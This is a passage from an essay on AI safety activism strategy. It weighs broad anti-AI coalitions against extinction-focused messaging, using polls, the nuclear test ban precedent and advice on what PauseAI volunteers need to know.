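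Extinction is the main concern of John Sherman, the podcaster who had promoted Stop AI, but he thinks campaigners must "take side roads to get to the destination," and that those who refuse are stuck. He imagines a family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI policy at his office, and a company is building a data center behind the local school. One child spends hours with ChatGPT, while another wants to leave college for construction work. Sherman would talk to all of them about what already bothers them.

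Sherman also wants ordinary people, rather than "strangers from a foreign land," to explain the issue in their own towns. This fits sociologists' findings on recruitment through friends, but it would give the groups less control over the message. A nurse who speaks at her own church will talk about what she finds convincing, which may differ from what the groups want her to say.

McCoy's explanation of the problem is harder to accept than his tactics. He traces the problems with jobs and surveillance to the enormous, unchecked power of a few billionaires, and thinks people who warn of extinction are describing the same underlying problem. But an elected government could also build an AI that nobody can control. Taking power away from billionaires might make a pause easier to win, but it would not by itself make superintelligence safe.

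### Measures that would leave the main danger in place

Leicht argues that AI safety's ideas and demands can't hold a mass audience, so a movement built around them will drift. He told Transformer that the causes drawing crowds, such as child safety and stopping data centers, don't necessarily make good policy. The worry is that a general movement against AI could win several of its demands and still leave companies free to keep building more powerful systems.

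| Concern | What might satisfy people | Would it slow the most advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | Retraining and income support | No |
| Copied art and writing | Payment for training data | A little, by raising costs |
| Data centers | A ban in one region | Only if companies can't build elsewhere |
| Harm to children | Age limits on chatbots | No |
| Autonomous weapons | A ban on their use | Probably not |
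| Extinction | A verified international pause | Yes |

The campaign against nuclear tests followed a similar course. In the late 1950s, researchers found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in milk and in children's teeth, and many parents joined the protests. The 1963 treaty ended most of the fallout, but the United States conducted more tests after it, underground, than it had before. The historian Paul Boyer's article *From Activism to Apathy* (1984) describes how most Americans stopped worrying about nuclear war in the years that followed.

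Concern about radioactive fallout in milk helped produce the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which fear of nuclear war alone had not achieved. An AI safety group that refuses allies whose main concern isn't extinction may keep its message focused on extinction but win no policy changes.

Suppose 10,000 people support a pause and half of them joined because of jobs. If the government offers generous help to people who lose work, and 4,000 of those 5,000 leave satisfied, 6,000 supporters remain, still more than the 5,000 the group would have had without a coalition. The larger loss is that the original 5,000 may have spent three years talking mainly about jobs, so politicians now think they have dealt with AI.

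A broad message can also drive people away. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, the writer Sloan (2026) describes joining a San Francisco march that July because it made a precise demand, that each leading company commit to pausing if all the others credibly do the same. Sloan would have stayed home if the theme had been "AI BAD." There may not be many people who feel this way, but in San Francisco some of them probably work for AI companies or know people who do.

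### Which warnings move people

Polls from 2025 and 2026 seem to contradict each other, mainly because they measure different things. In an October 2025 YouGov survey of 1,770 American adults, 53 percent thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). Transformer reports that in a 2025 Seismic poll, extinction ranked last among the public's concerns about AI in every demographic group. Someone who believes AI may kill everyone can still consider her job the more pressing problem.

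Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger issued warnings about extinction in September 2026. Later that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans were concerned about a threat to human survival, but they were still much more worried about people using AI to harm others. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reported that, in a Chapman University survey released in October, Americans feared AI's effects on politics and the economy more than climate change.

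People may also be worried without being willing to act. Extinction came last in Social Change Lab's March 2026 trial, which is still the best evidence on this. In other research from the group, autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the British public see AI as a threat. Tavera's choice of subject at the London march may therefore have suited newcomers better than the commenter thought.

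Yet six months after the trial, the extinction warning helped set off the surge of sign-ups to PauseAI UK that Foot reported. The group also took the warning to Downing Street under the theme *'10% Chance of Extinction'*, which International Business Times UK used as its headline (2026). One explanation is that a researcher who resigns from Anthropic and says why has much more authority than a paragraph in an experiment.

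The trial and the surge also involved different groups of people. Even 50,000 sign-ups would be fewer than one in 1,000 British adults, equivalent to about three people in a trial of 3,467. A message can fail to persuade the average person and still motivate a few people to volunteer. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* profiles one of them, Laiba Rehman, who put her astrophysics studies on hold because she thinks AI could cause extinction within two years. She now volunteers for PauseAI and helped organize an emergency protest after Coxon resigned. A campaign about electricity bills would probably not have motivated her to do this.

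It makes sense, then, to use the extinction warning to find organizers and nearer concerns to start conversations with everyone else. But public events reach both audiences. If a journalist at a march interviews someone who came because of jobs, readers will hear about jobs rather than extinction.

American polls give another reason to choose partners carefully. In 2023, 42 percent of liberals and 45 percent of conservatives worried about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61 and 44 percent, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. No one has shown that left-wing allies caused this gap, and Democrats may partly be reacting to the Trump administration's support for the industry. But a coalition mostly of climate, union and anti-racist groups would do little to close it, and the United States would need Republican votes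 to ratify a treaty.

### What volunteers need to understand

An AI safety volunteer needs to know enough to answer a legislator's obvious questions without saying anything false. She doesn't have to explain how a neural network learns, just as a climate marcher doesn't have to explain how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared light.

| Subject | What a volunteer should be able to say | What she can leave to specialists |
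|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Developers train AI systems rather than writing each rule, so they can't be sure what a more capable one will do | How training fails and how to test for it |
| The demand | A pause would stop companies from training more powerful systems, but people could keep using today's | Where to set the limit |
| Other countries | Every leading developer would have to stop together | How inspectors would check chips and data centers |
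| Likelihood | Serious researchers disagree, and some put the risk above 10 percent | Detailed forecasts |

PauseAI divides the work roughly this way and leaves drafting policy to other groups. In Germany, a co-leader of the chapter is the regular contact for policymakers. If a legislator asks how to verify a treaty, the co-leader should answer, rather than a student who would have to improvise.

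The numbers are the easiest part of the warning to get wrong. Hubinger's estimate was more than 10 percent within a decade. Foot's article changed it to 10 percent by the end of this decade, about six years sooner, perhaps by combining it with what Coxon had said. PauseAI's press release for the February march quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying that most experts put the chance between 10 and 50 percent if companies build superintelligence. In Katja Grace's 2023 survey of AI researchers, the typical answer was about 5 percent. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Russell was assuming that superintelligence gets built, but a volunteer who leaves out that condition gives a skeptical aide an easy reason to dismiss her.

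The same care applies to issues that volunteers take up from coalition partners. Minh Nguyen, the former climate activist, told Transformer that AI safety advocates and the wider anti-AI public disagree even about how much data center water use matters. If a volunteer exaggerates the water problem to please an ally, and the legislator's staff know better, they may also doubt what she says about extinction.

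People without technical careers can do this work. A volunteer in Tasmania wrote a single letter to a member of parliament, was offered a meeting, and asked one of PauseAI Australia's directors to go instead. That director is a mathematics teacher who claims no technical skills. But a colleague says these meetings depend on volunteers having technical research to point to.
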